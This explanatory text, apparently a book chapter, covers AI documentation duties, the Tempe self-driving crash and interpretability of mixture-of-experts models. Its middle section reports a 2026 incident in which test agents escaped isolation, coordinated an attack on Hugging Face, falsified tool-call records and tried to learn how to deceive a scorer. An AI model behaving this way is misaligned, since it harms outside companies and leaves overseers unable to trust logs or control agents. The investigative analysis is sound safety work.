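Most people who depend on an AI system can't inspect its code or logs, so they rely on what the developer has written about it and, after a serious failure, on what investigators find.

### What developers must record and what they publish

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date. High-risk systems include many used for hiring or credit decisions, and safety components of products such as lifts. The online shop's support assistant would probably not be classed as high-risk.

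Under Annex IV of the Act, the documentation must describe the system's architecture, "explaining how software components build on or feed into each other" and how they fit into the overall processing. It must also cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, its interactions with outside hardware and software, and the measures that let people oversee it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

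Annex IV therefore covers parts, roles and organisation, the three kinds of claim in the shop's description of its assistant. It also requires signed test reports, but these cover properties such as accuracy and robustness. Nobody has to test the architecture description itself, for example by changing one component's output and seeing how the next one responds. Providers keep the documentation for the authorities, so customers usually can't read it.

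Voluntary disclosure is patchy. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 agents. Only four had their own system card, a developer's report on a system's abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 agents and no third-party test results for 23. Most agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a reader might find a detailed card for the model but none for the prompts, tools and checks around it. OpenAI's tests after the 2026 incident described below suggest that these additions can greatly change behaviour.

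### Six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system made by Uber, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what each part did. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives this sequence:

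| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, outside the car's path | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continues |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane | Continues |
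| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continues |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works, one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Delay ends, car starts to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

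The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but changes in how the system classified her disrupted its prediction of her path. The system predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, and it stopped using those positions whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, it treated Herzberg as an object that had just appeared and wasn't moving. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

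Changing an object's label discarded its history. Nobody could have inferred this from a true description such as "The classifier identifies objects and the predictor works out where they are going", and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed it. "Bicycle" was more accurate than "vehicle" or "other", yet switching to it briefly returned the prediction to "stationary". Correcting the word list for the teddy bear had a similar effect on the captioning system.

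Uber's engineers had made a separate decision to add the one-second delay, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During the delay, the system held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard, and the operator could take over. A one-second delay matters little when a hazard is five seconds away, but here the unstable predictions had already used up most of the available time, and the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay.

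Even after the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed gradually and alerted the operator. The design therefore left the most urgent cases to the operator, who in this case got a fifth of a second's warning. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

The operator had spent much of the trip looking at her phone, and looked back at the road about a second before impact. "The operator monitors the road and takes over in an emergency" specified her job but did not accurately describe what she did on that trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

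The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Naming the operator's failure as the probable cause resembles TraceElephant's rule of blaming the component that should have caught an error. An engineer choosing what to repair would still need the whole table, because a more attentive operator would not fix the prediction fault.

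Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran revised software on the recorded sensor data and reported that it would have recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking about half a second later. Uber had changed several things in the software, so the result doesn't show how much each original fault contributed.

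#### Explanations from each subsystem

Gilpin (2024), in *Accountability Layers*, argues that explaining a single subsystem isn't enough when a complex machine fails. Gilpin instead proposes a hierarchy of subsystems that can each report on themselves and that communicate in a common symbolic language. This would help with the problem, raised by Zhu and colleagues, that explanations of different components often can't be combined because they use different units.

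In Tempe, such reports might have read "bicycle, previously other" and "stationary, no earlier positions available", and seeing them side by side would have made the connection much easier to spot. But this works only if the predictor reports that it has no history, and a designer who didn't expect the problem might have left that out. The operator is also part of the system, and no symbolic report from the software would show that she was looking at her phone.

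### What the Hugging Face investigators had to work with

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Many agents ran at once and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. The same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune (2026) gives the reports' lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

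OpenAI could examine its own infrastructure, its security alerts and the training of the models involved. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the period and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

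#### Finding out what was missing

METR initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and METR found the matching transcripts for only three. OpenAI later found six, and estimated from its own larger check that the initial transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

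OpenAI then supplied a broader set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR repeated the test with 100 random messages. It traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them and identified the probable author of each of another six. METR estimates that the final collection covers a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board.

This is a useful test for any log, because a log with missing entries can look complete when read on its own. An auditor of the shop's assistant could pick refunds at random from the bank records and check whether each has a matching run in the log.

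Another weakness of the transcripts was that some agents had experimented with falsifying the recorded results of their tool calls. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The examples were small, obvious tests. METR saw no extensive falsification but couldn't rule it out, and its first search for deception had missed even these cases.

OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, while METR writes that the false results appear in the transcripts it received. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received. Either way, a line in a trace such as "the calculator returned 68" is reliable only if the agent can't alter it.

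### Who did what

The two reports divide the same events differently. OpenAI mostly assigns actions to models. It attributes the main chain of the attack to an internal research model that it had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and it lists the actions of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the research model as the primary driver. This division helps in deciding which model to shut down, but readers learn less from it about how one agent influenced another.

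METR follows individual agents and their joint projects. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR identifies one agent as a major coordinator and estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

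Even the agents' names were hard to interpret. METR first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on its third visit that the name usually referred to an agent. METR was also unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. Tracing messages back to transcripts showed that each usually did, although agents sometimes confused one another's identities.

METR thinks some experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone, but says it is hard to tell how much of the agents' coordination helped them and how much distracted them. It also warns that the AI agents it used for analysis may have exaggerated how impressive the collaboration was.

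The reports cover different periods too. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's account begins in May, when agents in training first left messages for one another, and includes later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training runs that had rewarded agents for using tools and communication channels in unintended ways. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so METR neither confirmed nor disputed this explanation.

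### Inferring motives from what agents wrote

METR concluded that the agents' attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026) instead reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and in August OpenAI still described the behaviour as cheating by looking for solutions online.

According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, so they wanted information that would help them deceive the scorer. METR believes that OpenAI had never installed such a check, and that the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers.

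If METR is right, the attack is best explained by a component that did not exist. An accurate diagram of the evaluation would have left it out, so an engineer with only that diagram would not have known why the agents kept going after they had the answers. Explaining their behaviour also requires knowing what they had read about the system.

METR's evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. It asked AI agents to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. Each could receive several labels:

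| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two labels, so the table doesn't show which motive mattered more. METR's conclusion depends on a second classification, in which the main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the labels carefully. The evidence slightly favours METR's account over OpenAI's simpler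 one, which may well be right for a substantial minority of the agents.

The sample also came from a single hour, when the attack was already under way, and the agents that started it could have had different reasons from those that joined later. The labels are based on what the agents wrote about their motives, and reasoning text can omit a decisive influence.

Another concern is that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts because they were too long for three people to read. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of the model lying but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

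Results also depended on how METR worded a question. Using a strict classifier, METR found that at least 20 per cent of agents had expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

The reports also describe the faulty tasks differently. METR cites an estimate by the ExploitGym team that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These figures measure different things, because an unsolved task may still be possible, and a model may solve a task in an unintended way when the intended one is impossible. OpenAI adds that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198, which is good evidence that unsolved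 tasks and use of the board were connected.

### What looks obvious afterwards

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. One came on 27 June. According to OpenAI, staff investigated an alert and connected it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using a software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

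Someone had therefore worked out part of the correct description two weeks before the attack. They had identified the components and the unexpected connection between them, but had not predicted what that connection would make possible. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know in early July that the board existed or why it mattered. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

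Hindsight makes the important entries in a log much easier to find. Investigators who know about the attack can search for its earlier steps, as OpenAI did when it chose the first 285 transcripts. The staff on duty had to pick out the same signs without knowing what would follow. Judging their decision fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The Tempe table has the same limitation, because it leaves out everything the car was tracking except the one object that mattered.

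This doesn't excuse every missed warning. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so an unplanned channel between them meant the description of the system was wrong, whatever they used the channel for. That was a reason to investigate further, even for someone with no idea that the agents might attack another company.

### Which claims did anyone test by running the system again?

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of an OpenAI product. The original test had used a simpler setup. This supports OpenAI's claim that the surrounding system mattered, but the prompt and software changed together, so their effects can't be separated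 from this result. The experiments also don't show what would have happened with more than a thousand agents already exchanging messages.

OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system, in which another model examines risky tool calls before they run, on recordings of the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. This is evidence that it can detect such actions, but the recordings can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, and these agents were unusually persistent.

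OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning to use, and reports that those allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board. This is better evidence than a comparison of agents that happened to stop at different times, though part of the effect could be that a longer run gives an agent more chances to find the board.

Nobody tested METR's account of the motives in this way. METR couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. An informative experiment for this incident would be to tell some agents that the scorer checks only the final answer. If METR is right, far fewer of them should attack anything once they have that answer.

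## What can be said about learned parts that nobody gave a role?

Engineers chose the roles of the checker in the shop's assistant and the path predictor in Uber's car before switching them on, but nobody gave a role to most of the parts inside the language model that does the bulk of the assistant's work.

Training favours better predictions of the next piece of text, whatever division of labour produces them. Many divisions give the same answers, as with the named modules that took over each other's work. A neuron's position within its layer carries no information either, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, would leave every output unchanged. Rabiza observes that trained networks do develop specialised roles, often ones their designers didn't anticipate. Those roles would be fairly easy to find if each visible unit had exactly one.

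### Why units and functions often don't match

A neuron in a network outputs one number for each token, or piece of text. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several, often unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

A network can fit three concepts into two neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose the outputs of the two neurons are

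*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−½, √3/2), *c* = (−½, −√3/2)

for the three concepts. These are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. A later part of the network can detect a concept by multiplying the two outputs by the two numbers of that concept's arrow and adding the results. If only *a* is present, its detector gets 1, while the other two get −½ and can treat it as zero. If *a* and *b* occur together, their detectors get only ½ each, which is a weaker signal. The arrangement, known as superposition, therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

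Neither neuron in this example stands for a single concept. The first helps represent all three, and *b* and *c* are each spread over both neurons. If an engineer deleted the second neuron, the network could no longer tell *b* from *c*. She might then label it the neuron that distinguishes *b* from *c*. That label is correct for this experiment but would be a poor guide to a larger network where the same neuron helps represent hundreds of concepts.

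Researchers therefore often look for directions instead of neurons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to turn a model's internal numbers *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to reconstruct *x* from *z*. Ideally, each entry of *z* corresponds to one concept. But the researcher chooses the length of the list, and a longer list tends to split one entry into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues argue that this is a problem only for someone who expects a single true list. They also point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the property of the input that it represents. "The model has a feature for refunds" could mean either, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

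Some attention heads have backups. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found heads that copied the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little before took over much of the copying. Measuring only the damage from disabling the first heads would therefore have underestimated their role.

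### How a router selects experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Developers use this design mainly to save computation, although the name suggests a panel of specialists. Mixtral, which Mistral AI described in 2024, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two per layer for each token. Each token therefore passes through only 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters.

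Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give the output of such a layer as

*y* = Σ*ᵢ* *G*(*x*)*ᵢ* · *Eᵢ*(*x*), where *G*(*x*) = Softmax(TopK(*x* · *W_g*)).

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and *Eᵢ*(*x*) is expert *i*'s output for *x*. Multiplying *x* by the router's learned table *W_g* gives one score per expert. TopK keeps the *K* highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity. Softmax turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1.

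Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and *K* is 2. The weights of the top two are *e*²/(*e*² + *e*) ≈ 0.73 and *e*/(*e*² + *e*) ≈ 0.27. The layer outputs 0.73 times the first expert's result plus 0.27 times the second's, and the other two experts don't run.

Even a small model makes many such selections. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and selects four of 32 experts in each layer for every token, so a single token passes through 96 experts. Each layer has 35,960 possible sets of four. If the shop used this model, saying "the legal expert answered the question about returns" could describe only a small part of what happened.

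### How load balancing affects specialisation

A router left to itself tends to favour a few experts early in training. Those experts then receive more training and attract still more tokens, while the others stay idle. To prevent this, developers usually add a penalty to the error that training reduces:

*L* = *N* Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢPᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the average probability that the router gives it. With eight experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives *L* = 8 × 8 × (⅛ × ⅛) = 1. Sending every token to the same expert with near certainty gives almost 8.

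The penalty's effect on specialisation depends on which tokens the program counts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, explain that most training software calculated the penalty separately for each micro-batch, the few passages that one processor handles at a time. If those passages are all computer code, the penalty still pushes the router to spread their tokens evenly across the experts, so no expert can take most of the code. If the program counts tokens over the global batch, which mixes code with mathematics, literature and other text, one expert can take a large share of the code as long as others take more of the rest.

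Qiu and colleagues trained models both ways. With micro-batch balancing, the experts' selection frequencies differed little between code, mathematics and literature, and none exceeded 0.15. With global balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, and the models also performed better. The results below are for a model with 3.4 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

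| Tokens counted for balancing | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One micro-batch | 41.63 | 8.167 |
| The global batch | 43.48 | 8.038 |
| A random sample of the global batch, the size of a micro-batch | 43.37 | 8.041 |

The last row shows that the variety of the text, not the number of tokens, caused the difference. Because the researchers changed the training itself, this is strong evidence about why experts specialise. The roles of a model's experts can therefore depend on a detail of the training software that few descriptions of the finished model would mention.

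Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical reason. They write the internal state of each token as *hᵢ* = μ + ξ*ᵢ*, where μ is what the tokens have in common and ξ*ᵢ* is what distinguishes token *i*. In a simplified version of the penalty, the router comes close to perfect balance only if μ adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score. An equal addition changes neither which experts are selected nor their weights, so what the tokens share has almost no effect on routing. In a batch of only code, the shared part would presumably include the fact that the tokens are code.

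They found signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing penalty, but not in two models balanced by another method. The models also differ in other ways, including how their developers trained them, so the comparison supports the theory but doesn't isolate the cause.

Developers can also train experts to specialise by task. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary training left tasks spread across experts, with or without a balancing penalty. When training also rewarded sending each task to its own expert, tasks and experts matched clearly, and accuracy was comparable. Such experts are closer to designed parts, because someone decided which tasks to separate before training began.

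### Topic, syntax or neither?

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues examined Mixtral, expecting that some of its experts might specialise in subjects such as biology or philosophy. They compared which experts the router selected for different parts of The Pile, a large collection of text. The distribution of experts was almost the same for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy, and differed slightly only for a set of artificial mathematics problems.

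They did find some routing patterns related to syntax and position. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did the spaces that indent a line. In a middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) likewise reported no specialisation by topic when its router worked token by token. When routers assigned whole passages instead, a trained router and one frozen during training divided the text in similar ways.

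More recent work finds that routing differs more clearly by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the average weight that routers gave each expert for Hebrew and for English. In a Nemotron model, 18 of 128 experts received clearly more weight for Hebrew, 16 received clearly more for English, and 94 showed no clear difference. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of experts received more weight for one of the two languages. But these figures average experts with the same number across all layers, and expert 7 in one layer is a different network from expert 7 in the next. The averages could therefore hide strong but opposite differences in individual layers. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that some experts received more of the grammatical or syntactic test items, though no category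 went to only one expert.

#### The same few experts everywhere

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found a different pattern. They sorted the questions in MMLU into nine subject areas and recorded how much weight the routers in three models gave each expert. In the layers they describe in detail, between two and five experts ranked near the top for almost every subject and together received 30 to 70.5 per cent of the total weight. This group, which they call a "standing committee", seemed to handle question words and common function words such as "the", while specialised terms went to a changing set of other experts.

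The measurement may exaggerate how much the subjects share. Wang, Xu and colleagues generally recorded the weights at the last token of each question. If the questions all ended with similar wording, that token would have been routed similarly whatever the subject.

They also suppressed the committee in one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of questions DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered correctly fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so the result doesn't show that the committee is special. It is also weak evidence about reasoning or knowledge. With the committee in the deepest layer suppressed, the model gave no answer to 38 per cent of the questions and was right on only about 5 per cent of those it did answer, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing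 among four options. The change therefore probably disrupted the model's ability to produce an answer.

#### Similar text, different experts

Because a router only multiplies and adds, tokens with similar internal states must get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed this in five models and concluded that specialisation comes from how a model represents text, not from the router. Their measurements support their claim that similar states are sufficient for similar routing, but not their claim that similar states are necessary, since tokens with very different states sometimes went to the same experts.

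These internal similarities often don't match human ideas of a topic. The researchers took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, and recorded which experts handled each solution in three mixture-of-experts models. They measured overlap as the number of heavily used experts that two solutions shared, divided by the number that either used. Overlap was about 60 per cent both for solutions to the same problem by different models and for solutions to different problems by the same model, so which model wrote the text mattered about as much as its subject.

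A role can also change during a single reply. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon went to nearly identical sets of experts, but the sets diverged once the model began to answer the question. When the researchers removed 20 experts from each of the last two layers, keeping only the 12 that handled most of one handwritten paragraph, the model became less than 10 per cent worse at predicting the text of prompts but substantially worse at predicting replies, so testing only prompts would have made those 20 experts look redundant.

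#### Several unrelated specialities

An expert might also specialise in several unrelated things. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives two reasons to expect this. The first is that unrelated subjects rarely occur in the same passage, so they can share an expert without much interference, just as concepts that rarely occur together can share neurons. The second is that balancing the load within small batches forces text on one subject to spread over many experts.

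Researchers tested whether each expert has a single speciality. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described every feature in words, and a program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. The features of an expert with one speciality should all fall into one group, but each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. One expert handled instructions to a C compiler as well as the names of herbs and spices.

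This is good evidence against experts with one narrow subject, but the comparison with a single group is too strict, because an expert that specialised in medicine might cover separate groups for anatomy, drugs and diseases. Twenty features placed at random would occupy an average of 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 of the 50 groups, so these experts are noticeably more coherent than a random collection.

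The results are compatible with some useful specialisation. Lasy and colleagues cite two studies of this kind. In one, removing half of a model's experts caused little loss on programming tasks. In the other, disabling a small set of experts switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off. These studies show that certain experts matter for a task, but not that they do only that task.

### Labels written by a language model

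Nobody can read enough text to label thousands of units by hand, so researchers get language models to do it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*:

1. Researchers record a neuron's activation, its output number, for every token in many passages.
2. An explainer model receives passages in which the neuron was highly active, with the activations marked, and writes a short label such as "references to dates".
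3. A simulator model receives the label and other passages, without the activations. It estimates how active the neuron would be at each token if the label were right.
4. A program compares the estimates *sₜ* with the real activations *aₜ*. The score is essentially their correlation, cov(*s*, *a*)/(σ*ₛ*σ*ₐ*), which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

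Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of the labels, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8. A poor score can mean that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern or that no short phrase fits the neuron.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, applied a similar method to whole experts. A router may select an expert that then contributes almost nothing, so they ranked passages by the largest value of *gᵢ*(*x*)‖*Eᵢ*(*x*)‖, the router's weight times the size of the expert's output. The explainer wrote a label based on the top 20 passages and the words that the expert made more likely. A scoring model then judged which passages fitted the label, given ten where the expert was active and ten where other experts were active.

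Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, the measure that Subramanian and colleagues used for their named modules. The labels described narrow jobs. One expert in OLMoE added endings to chemical names, another continued patent documents, and a third closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens.

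#### Why the scores disagree

Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method under stricter rules and got much lower scores. For each expert, the test used 15 passages where the router had selected it and 85 where it hadn't, and the scorer had to reject matches based only on a shared word. Their own method, RouterInterp, showed the explainer passages grouped by feature, including some where a feature was present but the router hadn't selected the expert.

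| Labelling method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "active" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Lasy and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Some of the gap between 0.8 and these figures comes from how F1 depends on the share of passages that are real matches. If that share is *p*, always answering "active" gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That is 0.67 when half of the passages are real matches, as in Herbst and colleagues' test, but only 0.26 when 15 per cent are. An F1 of 0.8 on the easier test is therefore less impressive than it looks.

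The choice of passages matters even more for what a label means. Herbst and colleagues' labels describe the moments when an expert contributes most, so a label can be right about those moments but wrong about most of the tokens the expert handles. On OLMoE, 19 per cent of their labels were so narrow that they scored zero in the stricter test. It is safer to say that expert 17 in layer 15 is most active when LaTeX brackets need closing than to call it "the LaTeX expert".

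The best current labels still have high error rates. In one version of RouterInterp on gpt-oss-20b, the scoring model found on average 64 per cent of the passages that an expert had handled, and fewer than half of the passages it picked were right. A small check with human readers suggested that the scoring model was about as reliable as a person, so the errors probably come more from the labels than from the scoring model.

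Labels might improve as models use more experts and select a smaller fraction of them. Herbst and colleagues tested 12 models and found that single neurons in experts tracked concepts such as parts of speech better than neurons in ordinary layers, especially when routers selected a small fraction of the experts. Their method kept the best result from every expert in every layer, which gave mixture-of-experts models many more chances to score well, so the advantage may be smaller than it appears.

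### Does the labelled unit do anything?

A neuron can be active whenever a text mentions dates without the model using that activity to write dates. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) therefore tests labels for neurons in two ways. In the observational test, a label is right to the extent that the neuron is active on all the text the label describes and on no other text. The intervention test checks whether the model uses the neuron to carry the labelled concept to its output.

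The intervention replaces the neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another, to test whether the output changes accordingly. Suppose a neuron's label is "days of the week". An engineer could run the model on "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is" and insert the neuron's activation from the same sentence with "Friday" in place of "Monday". If the neuron represents the current day, the answer should move from Tuesday towards Saturday.

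Huang and colleagues applied both tests to the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates in the observational test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied. That doesn't prove the neurons were useless, because changing one neuron may have little effect if the concept is spread over many neurons or has a backup. But the label then describes a job the neuron shares with others, and nobody could use it to predict what changing that neuron would do.

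The newer labels for experts haven't yet passed an equivalent test. Herbst and colleagues checked whether experts contributed to the words their labels predicted. For example, one label implied that an expert should help to complete "the elephant in the room", so they measured how much it raised the score of "room" after "the". In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight contributors in its layer. But this test used OLMoE, which selects only eight experts per layer, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The router didn't select the expert in 80 per cent of control sentences, which were written for other experts.

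That is useful evidence that the labels predict routing in new sentences. Herbst and colleagues call it causal, but they calculated each expert's direct contribution without removing or replacing any experts. If they had removed one, the others might have completed the phrase anyway. They recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them by removing experts.

### Separate modules don't guarantee separate functions

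Experts in the same layer have no connections to one another, so we might expect each to have a separate function. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman (2025) tested this kind of reasoning in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They built small networks from two modules, gave each module its own image of a digit, and varied the number of connections between the modules. The correct output depended on the digits, so the modules could either divide the work or share it. The researchers then used several measures of how much each module specialised in its own digit.

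Structural separation was usually not enough to make the modules specialise. They did so reliably only when there were extremely few connections between them. Specialisation was also more likely when the networks had few resources, such as neurons, and when the inputs could be separated in a meaningful way. If the two digits tended to vary together, a module could learn about one from the other. The degree of specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single input, as information passed between the modules.

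These were toy networks, and the exact thresholds depended on their design. Still, the result shows why a diagram with well-separated boxes is weak evidence that the parts do separate jobs. Experts aren't directly connected to each other, but each layer adds their outputs together and passes the sum to every expert in later layers, so experts in a large model have plenty of opportunity to share work.

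### A microprocessor with misleading parts

Researchers can test whether a method can discover roles by trying it on a system whose roles people already know. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) did this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and some early game consoles. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and applied standard methods from neuroscience to its transistors.

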